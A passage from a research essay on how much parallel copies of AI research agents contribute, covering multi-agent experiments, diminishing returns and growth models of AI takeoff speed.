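| Identical agents | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 / 16 |
| Different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 / 12 |
| Different models | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 / 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 / 2 |

The finding that two varied agents can match sixteen identical ones is the most striking result, but also the least convincing when the agents vote. Because neither of two agents can outvote the other, a pair that settles ties by coin toss is right exactly as often as its members are on average. The varied pair's performance must therefore come from something other than voting, such as better prompts, a stronger choice of models, or the way the software handled missing answers.

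The larger groups avoid this problem, but their figures for identical agents are averages over the three models, so a mixed group could beat them and still do worse than sixteen copies of the best model. Yang and colleagues also give results for each model on formal logic. On that task, the mixed group beat the best single model in a debate but not in a vote. Sixteen mixed agents with personas scored 54.0% in the vote, while sixteen copies of Llama with personas scored 54.8%. In the debate, the mixed group scored 51.6% and the best single model, Mistral, scored 46.8%.

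Agents can also word their answers differently without making the group much more accurate. On school science questions, personas raised the estimated number of channels from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mixing models raised the estimate only to 1.25 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. This may be because personas mostly change how agents write, while using another model may add different knowledge.

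The seven tests cover arithmetic, logic, medicine, general science and common sense, and every question has a known answer, so none of them resembles open-ended research. A majority vote works if correct answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other. In research, only one agent may make the valuable proposal, and a vote would reject it.

The product study is closer to research in this respect, and its gain from mixing models was small. The pool from four companies scored 0.763, while GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied of the four models, scored 0.756 alone. But the four models averaged 0.736 individually, so pooling is a safe choice for a laboratory that does not know which model is most varied.

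One general reason to expect little from mixing today's leading models is that they give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, different models' answers to the same prompt were nearly as alike as answers from copies of a single model. Singer and Garzino Demo describe how companies compete for the top places on the same benchmarks, and this competition presumably makes their models more alike.

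However, developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a person. They can choose different training data, objectives and architectures to make models disagree. For example, a company could leave the 1954 ulcer study out of one model's training data, but nobody could make a gastroenterologist forget it. The overlap between today's products is therefore weak evidence about models designed to differ. But training a model from scratch costs vastly more than starting another copy or writing another persona, so a laboratory with thousands of copies would probably have only a handful of separately trained models.

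### Training one model to explore

A developer can also train a single model to explore more widely. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent based on the open model Qwen3-8B. "Night science" is an old name for the intuitive, wandering side of research. The agent develops a research proposal in up to five steps, and at each step it can search for papers, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption or write. For the first three, it chooses how creative to be from five levels described in words. Searches range from the proposal's own key terms at the lowest level to distant fields at the highest.

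Reinforcement learning then rewarded proposals that differed from earlier work, seemed feasible and addressed the problem. To test the agent, Kargupta and colleagues gave it the titles of 491 US National Science Foundation grants and had another model sort its proposals into seven research paradigms, or kinds of research idea. Coverage, the effective number of paradigms divided by seven, rose from 0.738 for the untrained model to 0.943 for the trained one, or from about 5.2 paradigms to 6.6.

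The creativity levels account for only part of the rise. An agent with the same training and actions but no levels reached a coverage of 0.888. When the levels only set the temperature, coverage was 0.792, which again suggests that random sampling works less well than specific guidance.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of ideas when the reward depended on how well an idea worked. Kargupta and colleagues got a different outcome, possibly because their reward was different. They had a model judge the text of proposals that nobody carried out, and they explicitly rewarded distance from earlier papers.

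It is also uncertain whether the training would help many copies working on one problem, because each proposal in the test answered a different grant title. Suppose the model always picks one paradigm for robotics and another for climate modeling. Its coverage over hundreds of topics could be excellent, but a thousand copies working on robotics would all pick the same paradigm. The reward doesn't discourage this, because it compares a proposal with published work, not with other copies' proposals.

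Even a single agent's proposals can become more original without becoming broader. Kargupta and colleagues trained another version with additional rewards for its intermediate steps. Its proposals won 61.6% of originality comparisons with proposals reconstructed from funded projects, up from 56.3%, but its coverage of paradigms was only 0.853.

### Choosing projects together

A laboratory can also leave the agents alone and change how it chooses among their suggestions. Xu and colleagues do this in a system called DivAlign. A model writes five candidate directions for each researcher and rates how well each one fits that person. The software then fills the portfolio one researcher at a time, always taking the candidate with the highest value of

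fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

Suppose the software has already assigned one researcher a project on medical image uncertainty. For a second researcher, the same project has the best fit, at 0.80. The next best project has a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.3 to the first. After the penalty for similarity, the repeat scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the alternative scores 0.77 − 0.06 = 0.71, so the second researcher gets the alternative, even though its fit is 0.03 lower.

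For the 95 researchers, choosing each person's best candidate separately gave an average similarity of 0.663 to the closest other suggestion. Choosing them together reduced this to 0.608 and barely changed the average fit, which went from 0.774 to 0.773. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet instead of Haiku, to write the candidates raised similarity instead, to 0.689 for separate choices and 0.620 for joint ones.

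Variety sacrificed little quality here because most candidates were nearly tied. Picking the best of five candidates instead of writing just one raised the average fit by only 0.002. On a problem with one clearly superior approach, the same rule would either lower quality more or leave the copies pursuing similar approaches.

The same method could assign projects to copies, with each copy proposing several and the software choosing among them. But the 95 researchers had different profiles, so their lists of candidates differed. A thousand copies with one prompt might all propose nearly the same five projects, which would leave the software with only five directions to choose from under any selection rule.

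### What weaker models cost

The most varied mix of models may include some that are weaker than the best one. None of these studies measured what happens as a laboratory adds weaker models step by step. How much weaker models reduce overall performance should depend on how the laboratory combines the models' results.

Weak members can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and they err independently. Their majority is right 74.4% of the time, which is better than their average of 66.7%, but the laboratory would do better to use the strong model alone.

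Adding a weaker model can still help if the laboratory can test every result and keep the best. Suppose all copies of a strong model take an approach that has a 50% chance of working, and a weaker model takes an unrelated approach with a 20% chance. If a few copies are enough to try an approach properly, using both models raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. But if the laboratory can't tell which result is good and picks one at random, the chance falls to 35%. Weaker models are therefore most useful in fields with cheap, reliable tests.

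Unusual ideas may also be worse on average. In the product study, the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less interested potential customers were in buying it. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas above the median for both novelty and customer interest, but the students produced more novel ideas that customers found unappealing. Matching the students' full range would also have added many of these unappealing ideas.

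Varied skills make a group more productive, but only up to a limit set by the range of demands on the group, according to simulations by Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*. Each simulated member has one core skill and is less able at tasks further from it. General-purpose models are less specialised than these simulated agents, so they may reach that limit with fewer kinds of member.

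Weaker models that share a log with stronger ones can waste more of the computing budget than they use themselves. In the experiments on GPU kernels, sharing alone helped the stronger model more reliably than the weaker one. In a mixed group, the stronger agents might also spend time on poor leads from the weaker ones.

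## How much does each added copy contribute?

In most experiments, each new copy added less than the one before, and in some, large groups did worse than small ones. Part of this decline would occur even with a hundred completely independent researchers, so the similarity of the copies does not explain all of it.

### Picking the best of many tries

Suppose that each copy attempts the same problem separately, that the laboratory keeps the best result, and that the quality of the results follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on extreme values in normal samples, gives a formula for how far the best of n independent results should lie above the average, in standard deviations:

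(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 tries, this comes to about 2.5. For 1,000 tries it is 3.24, so the extra 900 add only 0.74 between them.

Results from copies of one model are not independent, because a problem that suits the model's training suits every copy. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses a standard way to write results that are all equally correlated:

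result = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Here ρ is the correlation between any two copies' results, and each part has a standard deviation of 1. The shared part is the same for every copy, so choosing among copies improves only the copy's own part. The expected gain is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the copies were independent. If ρ is 0.75, that factor is 0.5, and the best of 100 copies should lie about 1.25 standard deviations above the average, about as high as the best of six independent tries.

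| Copies | Gain if independent | Gain if correlated at 0.75 | Independent tries with the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 2 or 3 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 23 |

The correlation of 0.75 is only an example. The studies of copies' ideas measured how similar their texts are, which is a different quantity, since two proposals can read alike and score very differently. But the formula shows why variety matters so much. If different instructions lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5, the gain from 100 copies would rise from 1.25 to 1.77. With the correlation still at 0.75, the laboratory would need about 2,900 copies to get the same gain.

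The calculation assumes that all copies are equally good on average, that every pair is equally correlated, and that no copy learns from another. It also assumes that the laboratory can tell which result is best. If great successes are more common than a bell curve predicts, large numbers of copies are worth more than the table suggests.

Most importantly, the calculation describes competing attempts at one problem. When copies divide a job, each does a different piece, so it doesn't matter if they think alike. A hundred copies could finish a hundred equal, unrelated tasks a hundred times as fast as one copy. Work that the copies can't divide then limits the speedup. If one copy has to do a tenth of the job before the others can start, no number of copies can make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

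### From one agent to eight

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding agents affects performance on 30 of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench. The agents share a pool of solutions. Each agent has its own GPU, takes one or two solutions from the pool, improves or combines them, and returns the result. The score is the percentile rank that the final solution would have had among the human entries.

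They ran one, two, four and eight agents for up to 72 hours and fitted a formula to the average rank P:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here N is the number of agents and t the number of hours. One logarithm gives the effect of more time and the other gives the effect of more agents, and both rise at a slowing rate. The formula multiplies them, so extra agents add little if they have little time to work. The constants γ and β set the scales for hours and agents, and α sets how quickly the group approaches the top. The equation for P turns g, which has no upper limit, into a rank below 100. The best fit was α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, and it explained 98% of the variation in the averages.

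With base-10 logarithms, which match the reported ranks, the formula gives a rank after 24 hours of 57 for one agent, 64 for two, 70 for four and 74 for eight. So the second agent adds seven points, the third and fourth add less than three each, and the last four add about one each.

The actual ranks after 24 hours were 56.8 for one agent, 71.2 for four and 71.8 for eight. After 72 hours, the eight agents were slightly behind the four, at 76.0 against 76.5. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so we can't tell from these results whether the last four agents added anything. We can't tell from the formula either, because it makes the rank rise with every added agent regardless of the data. It would give a thousand agents a rank of 87 after 24 hours, but nobody tested it beyond eight.

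Parallel agents made better use of computing time than a single agent. Eight agents running for three hours scored 59.9, while one agent using the same 24 GPU-hours scored 56.8. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that this gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. According to their formula, the best number of agents for a budget of C GPU-hours is √(γC / β), so doubling the budget multiplies both the best number of agents and each agent's running time by about 1.4. If the formula held that far, a thousand agents would be the best choice only once the budget let each run for about eleven weeks.

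Eight agents that started from scratch on every attempt scored only 65.2 after 72 hours, barely more than the 63.5 scored by a single agent that built on its earlier solutions. This test doesn't isolate the value of sharing, because the agents couldn't build on their own earlier solutions or on each other's.

In the other test, agents reported their own scores instead of having the system score every solution on data hidden from them, as it normally did. Eight agents reached a rank of 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent with reliable scores.

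Hambardzumyan and colleagues also point out that many winning solutions are public and may be in the model's training data. More attempts may therefore help partly by giving the model more chances to recall one.

### Up to a hundred agents and beyond

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, depending on the task. The best-of-n formula predicts about 75% however correlated the agents are, because correlation shrinks the gains from 20 and from 100 agents by the same factor. So a curve that flattens early does not by itself show that the copies have the same ideas.

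Agents that worked in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when agents worked in teams and 0.64% when they all worked alone. When the experimenters divided 100 agents running a small open model into teams of different sizes, the best team size was larger than one agent but smaller than all 100.

A laboratory can also spend its budget on longer sessions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two choices using Elo ratings. With independent sampling, ten times as many tokens always raises the rating by 400 points, which corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing. This is because the best solution overall is ten times as likely to be in a pool with ten times as many independent solutions. A rating based on wins ignores the margin, however, so the winner may be only slightly better. Continuing a single session eventually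 raises the rating more slowly than independent sampling does, and from then on new sessions are the better use of tokens.

There is little evidence on larger groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the largest fixed teams on record are in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where scores on 24-hour tasks rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. The paper also reports that OpenAI used far larger groups to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. But OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed. OpenAI's researchers also chose which version of the problem each group received, and moved agents and insights between groups.

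### Crews that did worse as they grew

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) found cases where adding agents made results worse. In its system, "analyst" agents propose experiments and other agents run them. All the agents see the results, criticise proposals and reorganise themselves into teams without a manager. The usual crew has nine agents, and the paper also tested crews of two, four and fourteen.

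| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how well mutated coronavirus proteins bind to human cells (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest crew never performed best. On the coronavirus task, the two smallest crews both beat the usual crew of nine, and the crew of fourteen did worse than a separate single-agent system, which scored 0.593.

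Most of these figures come from single runs, but repeated runs with nine agents give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Three nine-agent runs on the coronavirus task scored between 0.635 and 0.685, far below the two-agent crew's 0.874. On the drug task, three nine-agent runs scored between 0.830 and 0.867, so the fourteen-agent score there is not evidence that fourteen agents did worse than nine.

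The larger crews ran about as many experiments as the smaller ones. On the language-model task, the crew of two ran 51 experiments, about 25 per agent, and the crew of fourteen ran 50, fewer than four per agent. The added agents therefore mostly contributed more proposals and discussion. A crew that runs many experiments at once also has fewer chances to learn from one before planning the next.

Adding agents can still save time. Gao and colleagues estimate that if all agents worked simultaneously, two would take about 26 rounds on the language-model task, four about 10 and nine about 8. The three groups reached almost the same score, and most of the estimated saving came from going from two agents to four.

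When the crew stayed the same and the number of GPUs varied, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. The speedup with four GPUs was only 2.18-fold because more GPUs do not shorten the time the agents spend reading and reasoning. The figures are consistent with about three minutes of each experiment being fixed, however many GPUs there are. If that is right, even unlimited GPUs would make this crew only a little more than three times as fast as it is with one.

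### Faster results at a higher price

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote and tested programs for robot arms, and could copy or merge one another's successful methods. Each added agent came with its own robot and computer. Going from one agent-robot pair to eight cut the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into position from about five hours to two, and the time needed to master putting pins into narrow holes from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

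On the block task, eight times as many pairs made the work about 2.5 times as fast. Growth models express this relation with the exponent lambda. The eight robots used about 16 robot-hours in total, while the single robot needed five. On the pin task, token use per minute rose roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then much faster. Each robot also spent less of its time on experiments, because the agents spent more of theirs summarising the others' work. A company in a hurry may accept this inefficiency, but one with a fixed budget would finish more projects by running the robots separately.

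*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that divide a job between them. A main agent had to build a whole program, either alone or with permission to hand parts to subagents. When allowed subagents, it typically started seven to ten. On 30 random tasks to recreate an existing program, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points across three successive OpenAI models, and made the runs about three times as expensive.

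At equal cost, the subagents did no better than the single agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent's programs passed 67.6% of the tests after $3 of spending, while the groups had not yet produced a working program. When the subagents ran a cheaper model, the final result was worse than the single agent's. The gains are also uncertain. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about seven points on average, and more than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one task.

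Some of the gain did not require extra agents. On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. Telling a single agent to examine the original program thoroughly before starting raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by half. Subagents added only 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model that works for longer on its own.

The comparison was less one-sided when Lyu and colleagues had agents keep working for many hours on three hard tasks. At equal cost, the group finished clearly ahead on one task, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. When they gave a single agent an empty context every three hours, it did about as well as a new group of subagents with the same starting code and the same cost. Some of the apparent benefit of adding agents may therefore come from starting with an empty context.

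### Four reasons for falling returns

Each added copy can contribute less than the last for at least four reasons: the copies repeat each other's ideas, they spend too much effort on coordination, they lack the computing power for experiments, or the problem has little room left for improvement. These causes need different remedies, and most of these experiments can rule out only one or two of them.

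A shortage of computing power for experiments is the easiest cause to rule out. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every agent a GPU, and Xiao and colleagues gave every agent a robot, so neither result can come from agents waiting for equipment. Gao and colleagues' comparison of crews can't separate this cause from coordination, because the number of agents grew while the number of experiments did not. Doubling the agents and the GPUs separately, and then together, would show which was limiting the crew.

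If a later attempt beats an earlier result, the problem still had room for improvement. In the competitions, four and eight agents both reached a rank of about 76, but the same system reached 83 with a newer Google model. On the language-model task, scores also levelled off while improvement was still possible. Crews of two, four and nine agents all ended near 0.9777, and on a similar task Tan and colleagues found no gain from running four agents instead of one. But when Gao and colleagues let a crew continue from 0.9777 for another 93 experiments, it improved the score to 0.9730. Xiao and colleagues avoid having to interpret a plateau by measuring how long a fleet takes to reach a fixed score.

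The robot study also has the most direct evidence of coordination overhead, since it recorded both the idle robots and the extra tokens. Coordination can fail even when one agent manages several experiments. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running GPT-5 the data and code behind published papers, but not the papers' new methods. When the agent could run experiments in parallel, its average score fell from 39% of the published result to 13%. On one task, it started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may manage parallel work better.

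Garikaparthi and colleagues also found strong signs of overlapping ideas. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing important weights, though the agents gave their methods different names. Another copy would probably have produced another version of the same method.

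But repeated ideas do not prove that overlap caused a particular plateau, just as a falling diversity score per agent did not prove it in the discussion groups. The flattening between four and eight agents in the competitions could come from overlap, from how the system shares solutions, or from chance. An experimenter could test for overlap by adding the same number of copies to two groups. The new copies in the first group would get the usual instructions, and those in the second would get different research directions. If the best score rose only in the second group, overlap would be the likely cause of the plateau.

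## What would this mean for takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. Most forecasts of it depend on a feedback loop in which better software lets a company run more copies on the same chips, and those copies improve the software further. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If each added copy contributes less than the last, the loop is weaker than you would expect from the number of copies.

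Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over from human researchers, from any later acceleration. Overlap between copies reduces both, but it could prevent the acceleration and still leave a large initial speed-up. A thousand copies that often repeat each other's work may still be much faster than the people they replace, yet gain too little from each improvement to speed up further.

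### The growth model

Forecasters usually start from a model that economists developed in the 1990s:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

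Suppose AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of copies the company can run, so S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

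If, for illustration, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 93% (2^(−0.1)) as long as the one before. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many doublings would take only about fifteen times as long as the first, so real software would have to reach some limit before then.

Suppose that N copies achieve only as much as N^δ independent researchers, where δ (delta) is 1 if the copies don't overlap and 0 if they all do the same thing. This replaces λ with λ × δ. If δ is 0.7, also an illustrative value, the exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.42, which is below β. This overlap is enough to make progress slow down instead of accelerate, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last.

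The initial speed-up also shrinks, but does not disappear. The table shows how much faster research would go with more copies at a given level of technology. Its last column assumes that the copies' work doesn't overlap, but that increasing the number of copies more than a hundredfold adds nothing.

| Increase in copies | No overlap | Overlap (δ = 0.7) | Ceiling at a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
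| 10 times | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3,981 | 331 | 16 |

Overlap would be hard to distinguish from a hard ceiling in a test with a thousand times as many copies, but with a million times as many, the two differ by a factor of about 20. A fixed ceiling also rules out lasting acceleration, whatever the value of λ, because the useful workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

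The value of δ may change as the number of copies grows. In the earlier example of correlated copies, 100 copies were worth about six independent tries and 10,000 were worth about 23, so δ fell from 0.39 to 0.34.

### Estimates of lambda and beta

We can't use data on past progress to estimate λ and β separately. Technology has no natural unit, and measuring it by the square of A instead of A would halve β without changing anything real. Research effort and technology have also grown together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that such data can identify only combinations of the exponents, such as their ratio.

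The loop accelerates if λ/β is above 1, so we don't need to know λ and β separately. If technology grows at a steady rate, S^λ × A^(−β) must be constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give a ratio of 1.07.

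The table compares this with the estimate in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and with three earlier results that Tadepalli lists. The last column is the value of δ below which additional overlap would stop the acceleration.

| Basis | Ratio | Range | Lowest δ that allows acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
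| AI software after full automation (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | No acceleration even without overlap |

Chess programs appear here because direct evidence on AI research is scarce, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls software research arguably the closest proxy. Most of the central estimates are close enough to 1 that a modest amount of extra overlap would reverse the forecast. But the ranges are too wide to settle the question even without overlap.

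Only overlap beyond what is normal among human researchers belongs in δ, because the historical ratios come from human research and already include the normal amount. In the robot study, eight times as many agents and robots made the work about 2.5 times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.44. That exponent already includes any overlap between the copies, so multiplying it by δ would count the overlap twice.

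The size of the initial speed-up depends on λ, and forecasters mostly assume its value. Some have used 0.7. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, uses 0.75. With that value, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 178 times faster, almost three times the speed-up with 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden combine their ratio with guesses about the initial speed-up and the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI compresses more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. They allow for crowding among researchers, but they call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

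### A limit that rises with technology

In the growth model, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

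Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do it at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, so we could learn little from historical data about the limit set by parallelization technology.

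Growth after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the conventional forecast holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

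The simple growth model gives similar cases if the number of copies that can usefully work at once rises in proportion to A^c. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates as fast as before if c is 1 or more, and more slowly if c is between 0.83 and 1. Growth is steady at 0.83 and slows below that. The condition for acceleration is λ × c > β, which has the same form as the condition for overlap, so a slowly rising limit and a constant overlap have the same effect in the long run. In the short run, the best way to spend money differs between them, because a company that has reached the limit gains nothing from more copies until it has better tools to coordinate them.

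One reason for a limit is that experiments take time. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Trying every possible model at once is also impossible, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion models to try.

The other reason is that large numbers of copies help only if they can coordinate by making different plans, learning from each other's results and combining what they find. Trammell expects automation at first to greatly raise the number that can do this, because new copies need no training period and can share code and experiment logs directly. But he sees this as a single large jump, and thinks raising the number further would again take research.

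He calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, and suggests that an Einstein and a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. But he thinks investment in fine-tuning and in models that keep learning from their work should eventually allow AI teams to be more varied than human ones. In the growth model, δ would then rise over time and could pass 1. The experiments described earlier offer only limited support for his prediction about variety. In the product study, even the pooled ideas of four companies' models were slightly less varied than the students'.

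Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and record how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, and whether better tools change that size. Starting every group from the same program would help separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas becoming harder to find.

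Such results would give a direct estimate of λ × δ. If ten agents made 2.6 times as much progress as one, and a hundred made 6.9 times as much, the exponent would be about 0.42. If a thousand agents then did no better than a hundred, that would suggest a ceiling. As in the robot study, each agent would need its own equipment.

### More copies or better ones

The growth model also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

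Tadepalli instead models research as a range of tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on them. Running more copies on the same chips counts as a gain in efficiency. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, while gains in capability alone leave the company spreading a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

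Capability therefore sets a ceiling on what copies can add, even when they never repeat each other. With unlimited copies, research output in the model can exceed that of the human researchers alone by at most a factor of

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. With the paper's baseline of 0.61, unlimited copies could raise output about 6-fold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

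To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli used measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and assumed that AI can do any research task up to that length. By this estimate, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that remained for people. The estimated return on capability was 3.45 and the return on efficiency was 1.07. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49% of simulation draws that took the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion.

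The return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability in 80% of draws, and overlap between copies would reduce it further. With a δ of 0.7, it would fall from 1.07 to 0.75. The return on capability would not change, because it describes how fast the tasks left to people shrink.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much each improvement in a model has to help research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from a Claude model, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points gained since early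 2025, would be only about 9% per point. But they think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

Their paper also contains a rough exchange rate between better copies and more copies. It writes the effective number of AI researchers as

K × e^(γ × index)

where K is the amount of computing power that runs them, and estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. One more point on the index is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies, and sixteen points are worth between 11 and 122 times as many.

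One point would raise total research output by less than the 16% to 35% above, since people and experiments contribute too. Under the paper's assumptions, the gain is roughly γ times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Even with γ at 0.3, that share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach the 15% threshold. AI companies do not publish this share, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

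Tadepalli's model treats AI that outperforms the best people at a task, such as choosing what to study, as merely more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasters consider important. If AI judgement improves quickly, takeoff could be fast even if extra copies add little.

### Does AI progress need new directions?

Overlap between the copies' work slows research more if progress depends on rare, unusual ideas than if it comes from many routine improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had reduced the computing power needed to train language models. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance, and extrapolated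 the results to 2023 computing budgets.

They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The largest part came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, now the standard design. Another part came from a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Because gains multiply, the table gives each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

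| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The transformer's share of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and found them 8 to 29 times as efficient as LSTMs. By extrapolating, they estimate an advantage of 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared published models and credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of nine years of progress. It noted that this could be too low if the transformer had made it easier to use more computing power.

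That study estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold, 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations may fill the gap. But even if small changes explained the whole gap, their share would rise only to about 28%.

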